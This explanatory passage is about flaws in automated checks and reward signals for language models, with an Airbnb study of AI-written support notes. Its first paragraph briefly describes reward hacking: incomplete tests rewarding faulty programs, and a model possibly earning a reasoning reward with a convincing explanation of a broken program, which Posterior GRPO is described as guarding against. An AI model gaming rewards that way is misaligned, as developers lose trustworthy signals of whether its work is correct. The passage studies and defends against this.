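Checks can also reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A program that compares answers may reject a correct one in an unexpected format, so some developers use a small language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Incomplete tests reward faulty programs that pass them, and one response is to add a second reward for good reasoning. Posterior GRPO gives this reward only if the finished program is correct, so that a model can't earn it with a convincing explanation of a broken program. The second reward needs its own judge, which has the same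 problems as other judges.

Real outcomes cover more than tests do, but they are harder to trace to a particular text. When Airbnb introduced automatic notes for its support agents, Wu and colleagues compared the pilot sites with the others before and after the introduction. Time per case fell by 3%, and by up to 9% in the most complex cases. Such a small change is detectable only over very many cases, so it can't be used to score a single note.

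Handling time also doesn't measure whether the notes are true. A note that leaves out an agent's promise is quicker to read, but it causes harm later, when the customer calls back and the next agent doesn't know about the promise. Customer satisfaction didn't change noticeably, but the surveys went out within 14 days of a case closing, and the published comparison covers only the first month. Airbnb used GPT-4o to judge truthfulness and an auditor's labels to check GPT-4o's verdicts.
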